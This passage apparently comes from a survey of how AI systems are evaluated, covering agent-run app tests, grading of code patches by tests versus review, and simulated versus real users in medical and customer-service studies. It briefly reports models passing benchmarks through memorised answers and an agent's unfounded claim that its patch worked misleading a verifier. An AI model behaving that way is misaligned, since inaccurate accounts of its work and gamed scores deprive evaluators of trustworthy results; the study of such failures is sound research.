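The researchers compared the probes with two simpler methods on the working features that AppEvalPilot had failed when running on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One was the plain retry. The other gave the agent the diagnosis and resumed from the chosen step, but used no probes. The table shows the share of these features that each method rescued:

| Method | WebDevJudge-Unit (114 features) | RealDevBench (132 features) |
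|---|---|---|
| One plain retry | 17.5% | 32.6% |
| Two plain retries | 28.1% | 46.2% |
| One retry with the diagnosis | 20.2% | 37.1% |
| Two retries with the diagnosis | 30.7% | 43.2% |
| One round of probes | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Two rounds of probes | 59.6% | 62.1% |

On WebDevJudge-Unit, the probes were clearly better than plain attempts. A round contains up to three probes, so the fairest comparison is with three plain attempts, which succeeded at least once for only 28.9 percent of the features. The diagnosis alone added little, so most of the benefit came from making the agent try something different.

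On RealDevBench, two plain retries came less than one point short of a round of probes. A third retry, which the researchers don't report, could easily have closed that gap. They also tested plain retries only on working features, so the results don't show how many broken features a retry would have passed by mistake. If there were none, two plain retries would have raised AppEvalPilot's accuracy on RealDevBench to 79.3 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for one round of probes.

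### Accuracy and the always-pass baseline

Two rounds of probes raised accuracy from 69.9 to 78.3 percent on WebDevJudge-Unit and from 65.0 to 81.6 percent on RealDevBench. The RealDevBench result looks less impressive given that an evaluator would score 78.8 percent on the same cases by passing everything. One round of probes scores just below that baseline, and two rounds beat it by 12 cases.

Accuracy can mislead when most features work, so a fairer measure is balanced accuracy. It averages two shares, the working features that the evaluator passed and the broken ones that it failed, so passing everything always scores 50 percent. The following figures come from the published counts:

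| | False fails | False passes | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebDevJudge-Unit** (279 working, 223 broken) | | | | |
| AppEvalPilot alone | 114 | 37 | 69.9% | 71.3% |
| With one round of probes | 62 | 57 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| With two rounds | 46 | 63 | 78.3% | 77.6% |
| Pass everything | 0 | 223 | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| **RealDevBench** (338 working, 91 broken) | | | | |
| AppEvalPilot alone | 132 | 18 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
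| With one round of probes | 70 | 22 | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| With two rounds | 50 | 29 | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Pass everything | 0 | 91 | 78.8% | 50.0% |

By this measure, the probes improve results on both sets, but the gain on RealDevBench is about 6 or 7 points instead of 16.6. The second round on RealDevBench corrected the verdicts on 20 working features but wrongly passed seven broken ones. This raised accuracy but lowered balanced accuracy, because the seven were a larger share of all broken features than the 20 were of all working features.

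Accuracy can also mislead when most features are broken. Chi and colleagues report that their judge verified game requirements with 81.6 percent accuracy when it could play the game. This matches the average of its success rates on working and broken requirements, so it appears to be balanced accuracy. Because 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, the judge's ordinary accuracy would be about 76 percent, lower than the 78 percent it would get by calling everything broken.

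On WebDevJudge-Unit, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 judged 75.1 percent of tasks correctly by reading the code alone. AppEvalPilot was less accurate than that without probes, and only 3 points more accurate with two rounds of them. The gap in balanced accuracy was a little larger, with AppEvalPilot scoring 77.6 percent after two rounds and GPT-4.1 about 73 percent.

The probes also helped another agent, UI-TARS running on Gemini. After two rounds, its score rose from 54.8 to 76.9 percent on WebDevJudge-Unit and from 52.9 to 74.6 percent on RealDevBench. The RealDevBench score is still lower than it would be if the agent marked everything as passed.

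### More passes, including wrong ones

DiagEval rechecks only failures, so it can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. It can therefore correct false fails but not false passes, and it may add new false passes. On WebDevJudge-Unit, two rounds removed 68 false fails and increased false passes by 26, from 37 to 63.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On WebDevJudge-Unit, it is worthwhile if a false pass does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false fail. On RealDevBench, the first round removed 62 false fails and added only 4 false passes, so it would be worthwhile even if a false pass were 15 times as harmful. The second round removed 20 false fails and added 7 false passes, a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

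A developer who has to investigate every reported failure would probably accept the trade, because on RealDevBench two rounds cut the reports from 205 to 112 and raised the share of real faults among them from 36 to 55 percent. The trade also makes sense for comparing models, as long as the extra false passes don't favour one of them. It is harder to defend in the last check before releasing a payment page, because the probes passed 11 broken features on RealDevBench that would otherwise have stayed on the developer's list.

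In the car study, *ARIA* had the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 repeat every scenario that the single agent had marked as failed. False alarms fell from 18 to 8, and all five real faults were still reported, but five are too few to show that rechecking won't hide real faults. The final verdicts were right in 20 of the 28 scenarios that the agent completed, while passing all 28 would have been right in 23.

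Some widely used testing tools also respond to a failure by first trying to repair the test. Playwright includes an agent called the healer, which replays a failed test, looks for an equivalent button or route on the current page and changes the test to fit. It repeats this until the test passes or it reaches a limit, and if it classifies the feature as broken, it marks the test as skipped. These repairs are convenient when a developer has only renamed a button. But as with the probes, repeated attempts can produce a pass even though the app is faulty, and a developer who looks only for failed tests could overlook a skipped one.

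A third verdict would prevent some of these errors. Chi and colleagues let their judge call a requirement unverifiable, while DiagEval must choose between pass and fail. If it runs out of probes before the score reaches 0.7, it fails the feature even if the score suggests that the agent was to blame. For example, if the score starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.34 after three failed probes of type A, DiagEval still fails the feature after one round. If it reported such cases as unresolved, developers would know to check them by hand.

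*ARIA* shows the value of this. In another version, separate agents chose the actions, found the controls and judged the results. On its first pass, this version raised 10 false alarms instead of 18, partly because it stopped with an error in 8 scenarios when it couldn't continue. Two of those 8 contained real faults, so someone still had to look at them.

Repeating a test can also show which verdicts are unstable. The researchers ran six of the car scenarios five times each. A broken language setting failed every time, but a working switch for the Wi-Fi access point passed once, failed twice and ended in an error twice. The tester would have learned very little from testing the switch only once.

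### What each verdict costs

AppEvalPilot cost an average of 7 cents per test on WebDevJudge-Unit with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One round of probes raised the average to 12 cents, and two rounds raised it to 15 cents. On RealDevBench, the corresponding costs were 11, 18 and 23 cents.

When AppEvalPilot used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, for every test, it cost about 40 cents per test and was right 74.1 percent of the time on WebDevJudge-Unit and 69.9 percent on RealDevBench. Gemini with one round of probes was more accurate on both and cost less than half as much, including the calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the diagnosis.

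On RealDevBench, one round of probes may cost only about a cent more than two plain retries, which rescued almost as many features. *DiagEval* lists 18.3 cents for the probes and 5.7 cents for the retries, but the probe figure includes the original test and the retry figure appears not to, since that test alone cost 11.2 cents.

Costs rise quickly for longer tests. Bian and colleagues reported 26 cents for a whole web app in 2025, or 1 to 2 cents for each of its 15 to 20 test cases. In the car study, the single agent cost $3.01 per scenario and the version with separate agents cost $4.64. Repeating the failed scenarios with the stronger model accounted for 72 percent of the single agent's cost, more than running all the tests the first time.

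*RippleGUItester* (2026), which searches desktop programs for bugs introduced by a code change, took an average of 54.8 minutes and cost $5.99 per change. Operating the program accounted for 62 percent of the cost, and deciding what to test accounted for 4 percent.

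## Running tests against reading the change: software patches

The apps in the earlier sections were new, so researchers had to devise tests for them. When an AI system changes existing software, the project usually has tests already, and a program can run them without anyone reading the change. Most benchmarks grade such changes by running tests, a practice HumanEval made standard. Real projects also rely on people reading the code.

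A patch is a set of edits to a project's files. A contributor submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project.

The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 Python projects. The AI system gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human contributor solved it, and has to write its own patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of hidden tests grade the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch solves the problem, while the second already passes and is run again to check whether the patch has broken anything else.

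### Choosing among 26 attempts

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) compared running tests with reading the change as ways to choose between patches. A model trained for the paper attempted every SWE-bench Verified problem 26 times. A single attempt solved 34.4 percent of the problems, but for 64.4 percent at least one of the 26 attempts was correct. A verifier (a program that scores patches) then picked one of the 26 without access to the hidden tests.

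The verifier that ran code started with the project's existing tests and kept only the patches that did best on them. Another model then wrote new tests for the reported problem, and each remaining patch got a point for every new test it passed.

The other verifier was a model that ran nothing. It read the problem, the patch and the record of the agent's work, including the agent's thoughts, its commands and their output. It then predicted YES or NO for whether the attempt was correct, and its score was the relative probability of YES:

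s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Reading the patch without the agent's record | 37.6% |
| Reading the patch and the agent's record | 42.8% |
| Running tests | 43.7% |
| Hybrid of tests and reading | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Both verifiers improved at first as the number of attempts grew, but soon levelled off at about 43 percent. The tests often produced ties. For most of the problems Jain and colleagues examined, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Many tests passed on the buggy code, and many others failed on the correct fix, mainly because the tests themselves had errors. For a few problems, up to 10 percent of the tests were "toxic", the researchers' term for tests that pass incorrect patches and fail correct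 ones.

The reader's scores could take any value between 0 and 1, so ties were rare, but the agent's own account could mislead it. In one case, the agent wrote that its fix worked and that it had handled edge cases. The patch was wrong, but the reader approved it, and an analysis showed that the reader's attention had concentrated on those statements.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the reader relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. Their figures support this only in part. Removing the whole record lowered the result by 5.2 points, but removing just the thoughts lowered it by 1.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the commands and their output, which would include the results of any tests the agent had run. (The thoughts mattered more for the share of attempts that the reader classified correctly. This was 71.8 percent with everything, 68.8 percent without the thoughts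 and 68.0 percent without the record.)

The reader ran nothing itself, but it had evidence from someone else's runs. Without the record, the result was 37.6 percent, only about 3 points better than a single attempt. That setup is closer to read-only evaluation as defined in the first section.

### Tests first, reading for ties

The hybrid first shortlists the patches with the highest reading scores, then ranks them by reading score plus the number of new tests passed. Because the reading score can't exceed 1, it mostly breaks ties in this ranking. Suppose patches A and B each pass eight tests and have reading scores of 0.3 and 0.9, while patch C passes nine and has a reading score of 0.2. B beats A, but C beats both if it made the shortlist.

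Without the shortlist, the hybrid solved 49.8 percent of the problems, so most of its gain over tests alone came from breaking ties. In WebDevJudge, by contrast, combining the reader and the agent kept all of the reader's false passes and raised agreement with experts by only about one point. The task in *R2E-Gym* was also easier in one respect, because a verifier can choose the best of several patches without knowing whether any of them is good enough.

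"Solved" here means a patch passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. A reader got no credit for preferring a clearer or safer patch, so the experiment can't measure all the benefits of reading.

The later *SWE-RM* (2025) uses a reader to score attempts during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Reading is appealing because it can give partial credit, while tests give only a pass or a fail. But a reader used for training has to do more than pick the best attempt. One that always scores right patches at 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.8 would pick correctly every time, but training would reward both. *SWE-RM* therefore also measures how well a reader separates right from wrong patches and whether its scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80 percent of the patches it scores at 0.8 are correct.

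In January 2026, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* still described a trade-off between running tests and reading the change. Running tests takes account of the real software environment, but each problem can need its own sandbox. Reading takes less setup but can be less reliable, and its judgments sometimes depend more on a patch's style than on whether it works.

### Patches that pass but aren't ready to merge

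METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with full reviews. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human contributors' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 patches, each for a different task, and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

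Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or data types. One didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four patches, about a third of the time a person took to complete a typical task from scratch. The estimate is rough, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

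METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with actual maintainers. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written any of the patches.

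The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so reading is also a noisy way to judge a patch. Many of the rejections were probably over small points, since the maintainers rated these patches, on average, as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable.

METR allowed for this noise by dividing each model's merge rate by 68 percent, so a merge rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge rates. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The published figures imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40 percent of these patches before the adjustment.

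The adjustment depends on just 47 human patches, so the 68 percent could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI systems. But the systems had only one attempt each, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review.

The maintainers couldn't use the projects' automated checks because the code was too old for them, so the study mostly compares running tests with expert reading. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

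- **Code quality:** the code is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch solves the problem but damages something else.
- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly solve the problem.

The last two are faults in behaviour, which tests are supposed to catch. The tests missed them because they didn't exercise the affected behaviour.

The reasons patches fell short also changed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. On many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 failed only on code quality. A test score can therefore rise without the patches becoming much more useful to a maintainer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. It was the newest model in the study, so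 the figures don't describe current systems.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had compiled in 2024 by removing unfair problems from an older set. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

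The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the 138, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool recognise Python type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human contributor wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the problem description, so a patch that works but calls the function something else fails before the tests check its behaviour.

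In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't request. One human patch had solved three problems in a mathematics library, but the models were told about only one. They often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI audited. Those 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, not counting any flaws in the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark was flawed.

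METR found fewer cases of valid patches failing the tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a correct patch could fail, whereas METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which could be wrong even if the tests they failed were unfair.

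An AI system can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their human solutions, which are public and were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled from the project's release notes that a later version added it. A higher score may therefore mean that a model remembers more of the benchmark.

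OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. Under a researcher's supervision, agents that could read the code and run the tests flagged 200 problems. Human engineers flagged 249.

Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the problems are broken, a model that passes 80 percent must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests, memory, and lucky guesses could each explain some of those passes.

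### Grading a patch for merging

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) appeared in October and keeps most of the first version's methods. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

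The grading combines running with reading:

- **Behaviour.** A program runs hidden tests on the patched code. If valid solutions could use different names or wording, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that the two fit together.
- **Build and style.** The program runs the project's own checks.
- **The agent's tests.** The program runs them on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there can't detect the original problem.
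- **Scope.** Rules limit which files the patch may change and by how much.
- **Code quality.** A language model reads the patch and scores it against written criteria.

Adapting the tests would solve the problem with `get_annotation`, but a model that can edit the code under test might repair a real fault by accident. The adjustable locators in WebCompass carry a similar risk.

Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

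One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints a program's warnings to the error output, and to use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares the output would pass. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer treated this as a blocker. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch, given how often METR's reviewers disagreed with earlier decisions to merge.

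The same task shows a limit of running the agent's tests on the old code. Any test that calls `LOG_WARNING` fails there because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing useful. Someone still has to read the test to see what it checks.

### Paths that no test takes

Running tests gives direct evidence, but only about the behaviour that the tests exercise. Reading a patch can show whether it changes more than it should and how hard it will be to maintain, as in the `LOG_WARNING` case. A reader can also follow a path through the code that no test takes.

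For example, suppose the to-do page from the first section also has Edit buttons, and the code attaches their handlers in the same faulty way. A user reports that Delete doesn't work on new items. An AI system fixes Delete, and the hidden tests, which add an item and delete it, pass. Edit still fails on new items, but nobody reported that and no test covers it. A reviewer who reads the surrounding code can see the same mistake a few lines away.

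FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on faults like this, through what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria. These cover what a capable developer should infer from the request and the existing code, such as the need to fix every instance of a bug when the report mentions only one. Once a maintainer has thought of the other instances, a test can check them. Running the test is worthwhile because reading alone can raise many false alarms, as CATTest's code reader did.

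Merged code can also contain such faults. While preparing the tasks, Cognition had agents audit the solutions the projects had merged, and one agent found a security vulnerability. In 80 percent of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the merged one.

### Scores on FrontierCode 2.0

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 percent for its new model Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology site that published IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*. That was the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The table combines scores from this article with those that Cognition published in October:

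| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not given | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

By the maintainers' criteria, about half or more of Fable 5.2's patches were good enough to merge. Its score was 49.1 percent, and the share of patches that cleared every blocker must be at least that high, because a patch that clears them all can still lose points for quality.

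The gap between strong and weak models is much wider in the new version. One reason is that the tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89 percent more lines on average than in version 1.1. The blocker rule may be another, because the new tasks have 43 percent more blockers. If the number per task rises from seven to ten, a strong model that meets each blocker 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, sees its chance of meeting them all fall from 70 to 60 percent. For a model that meets each one 85 percent of the time, the chance falls from 32 to 20 percent, a much larger proportional drop.

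The same rule magnifies grading errors, because one mistaken blocker gives a good patch a score of zero. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by having each task's author check that a valid solution unlike the reference one passed, and also try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. They report an 81 percent improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer false passes and false failures. They say the figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but don't explain how they decided which patches were correct.

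Outsiders can't easily check the grading, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data. On its benchmark pages, Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

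## Simulated users and real ones: medical advice and usability tests

A program can test a software patch, but medical advice works only if a person describes the problem, understands the reply and acts on it. Having a judge read the advice or giving the model a medical exam doesn't test those steps. Researchers can test them with recruited participants or, more cheaply, with simulated users.

### A trial with 1,298 people

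Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026; preprint April 2025), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

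The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

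The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later had a model play the patient:

| | Models alone | Real participants using a model | Simulated patients using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

Chatbot users chose the level of care about as well as the control group did, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

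The first row of the table probably exaggerates how much was lost between model and user. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several possibilities has more chances of a match than participants, who named only 1.33 conditions on average. The second row is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer, and the gap there is at least 12 points.

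Scores on exam questions predicted these results poorly. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20 percent of the participants who used it got that scenario right.

### Where the conversations broke down

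Information got lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. When participants described the scenario in their own words, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 91 to 99 percent when the chatbots received the scenario's full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

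Even when a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, about half or more of participants' final answers left it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 39 percent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. A chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A test that sends one fixed message per scenario would have found only one of these replies.

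The participants weren't ill, and real symptoms might have made them more careful or more anxious. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better follow-up questions, though higher exam scores alone wouldn't show that they do.

### Patients played by a model

For the last column of the table, GPT-4o played every patient. Its instructions were to have no medical knowledge, use plain language, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. It talked to each of the three chatbots ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

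The simulated patients scored almost the same as the models did alone at choosing a level of care. Their scores for naming conditions were closer to those of the real participants, but still much higher.

A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To check, the researchers fitted a line to predict real participants' score on each scenario from the simulated patients' score. For level of care, the slope ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, depending on the chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong. A slope of 0.33 therefore means that people did roughly 33 points better on scenarios the simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong.

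That would be a helpful hint, but with just ten scenarios per chatbot, the margin of error clearly excluded zero only for GPT-4o. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative, so the simulation didn't help predict where people would struggle.

### How to build a simulated customer

A simulated user usually has a persona, a goal, some facts that the system under test has to ask for, and a rule for when to stop. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines these for customer service, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

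In one task, a model is instructed to play Mei Davis, a customer who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent under test doesn't see these instructions. It has the shop's rules and tools for reading and changing the order database, which the customer can't see.

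The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop signal. A program then checks that the database matches the only correct outcome, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else, and that the agent's messages included both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Any conversation that meets both conditions passes, so the check can miss misconduct such as returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

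A simulated customer can make the same request many times with no memory of earlier attempts, which lets researchers measure consistency. HumanEval's pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If c of n trials of a task succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials has a pass^1 of 80 percent but a pass^4 of 33 percent. Repeating the task with people would take ten different participants, whose differences would be hard to separate from the agent's inconsistency.

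The simulated customer can also make mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor, reports a manual review of conversations that found customer errors in 40 percent of the shop tasks and 47 percent of the airline tasks. In 12 and 13 percent of the tasks, respectively, the errors made the task impossible, so the agent was wrongly recorded as failing. The customer can also make a task too easy, for example by revealing information before the agent asks for it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) is designed to measure this risk.

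Better instructions and tighter limits on what the simulated customer can do reduce such errors. In *VitaBench* (2025), the customer answers "I don't know" when the agent asks for a fact that isn't in its instructions, and two annotators gave its conversations an average of 9.48 out of 10 for fidelity. But a simulated customer that follows its script can still differ from real customers, who often leave things out or misunderstand what they read.

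### Real customers on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every case.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the user, with a highest rate of 77.8 percent. Its success rate was below 63.6 percent with each of the four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

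Differences in the conversations may explain why simulated customers are easier to serve. Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1 percent were short and 49 percent were polite, compared with 29 percent and 15 percent of people's. People also complained more openly when something went wrong.

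In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a smaller overall gap but larger errors on individual kinds of task. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels defined by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The average success rate was 50 percent with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2 percent with participants in the United States.

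But on the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 31 percent of the time. On those where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39 percent of the time. Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulation were perfect. The agent may fail a task five times in a row and still have a 10 or 20 percent chance of success on each run, so it would probably also have done better on the hardest tasks in a second set of simulated runs.

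Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) warns of the same problem after comparing people with an agent on 84 tasks in text-based interfaces. However, the agent tended to use more reasoning text on the tasks that took people longer, with a rank correlation of 0.62. So a simulation may show which tasks are demanding even if it is wrong about who completes them.

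The average also hid differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of the tasks given to White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those given to Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second group had only 22 people. A test with the usual single simulated customer can't reveal such a gap, and its results also depend on which model plays the customer. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role raised the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent across all the shop tasks.

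Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24 percent of those with people, where the customer was usually responsible. Developers who rely on simulation may therefore work on the agent's execution and neglect its ability to handle confused or incomplete requests.

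Some of these human errors may come from the experiment, because the participants in both studies were playing a role. Someone who forgets to ask for a refund in a role-play might remember if the money were their own. The gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be smaller than the one measured. It could also be larger, because real customers may be angrier or in more of a hurry.

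Changing a simulated customer's instructions also does not reliably make it more human. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *Lost in Simulation*, however, asking for less politeness reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation had represented worst.

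### Simulated visitors in usability tests

A usability test checks whether people can find their way around a product, so the researcher wants to see where ordinary users have difficulty. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that simulates the participants. The researcher supplies one example persona and a mix of ages, incomes or other traits, and the system generates up to thousands of matching personas. Each persona then browses a real website, unlike the agents in earlier sections, which click through an app only to test whether it works.

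The agent runs two processes at the same time. The faster one reads the page, plans the next step and clicks or types. The slower one reflects on what has happened and produces stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Both use a shared memory. The visit ends when the agent completes its task or closes the browser, and the researcher can then replay the visit or interview the agent about it.

In a trial, 60 personas visited a test shop to buy a jacket, and 45 bought one. Five user-experience researchers then studied the records. One noticed that non-binary personas bought less often and found a case where the agent searched for a unisex jacket, opened a women's jacket and left without buying. This could reflect a real gap in the shop's range. Another researcher noticed that the study plan counted actions without distinguishing between kinds of action, which was a weakness.

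The five researchers rated the data 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. No real shoppers did the same task, so the trial can't show whether 45 purchases out of 60 was realistic. The developers present the system as a way to try out a study before recruiting people, and the results support that more modest use.

Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, did compare models with people. Ten participants and two models worked through tasks in a language-learning app or a travel-booking app, explaining each step aloud. Each app had six tasks:

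| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Points of confusion noted, on average | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The people found ten points of confusion in total, and the 16 model runs found three in total. In one task, a participant looking for a lesson about food couldn't decide between "courses" and "everyday conversation". The model also considered both, but it picked the more likely one and didn't mention that the choice was confusing. People also misremembered where they had seen a feature, while the model had a complete record of its earlier steps.

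Earlier versions had wandered around the apps, so Zhong and colleagues told the model to list every plausible next step and rate each one. This made it navigate more efficiently but less like a newcomer.

They then asked GPT-4 directly how confusing each screen was as it went through the app. When it flagged a screen, the odds that a person had found that screen confusing were 5 to 8 times as high as for other screens. When it judged isolated screenshots without going through the app, its predictions were much weaker, with odds less than twice as high. A model may therefore be better at predicting confusion than at acting it out.

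### Too much alike

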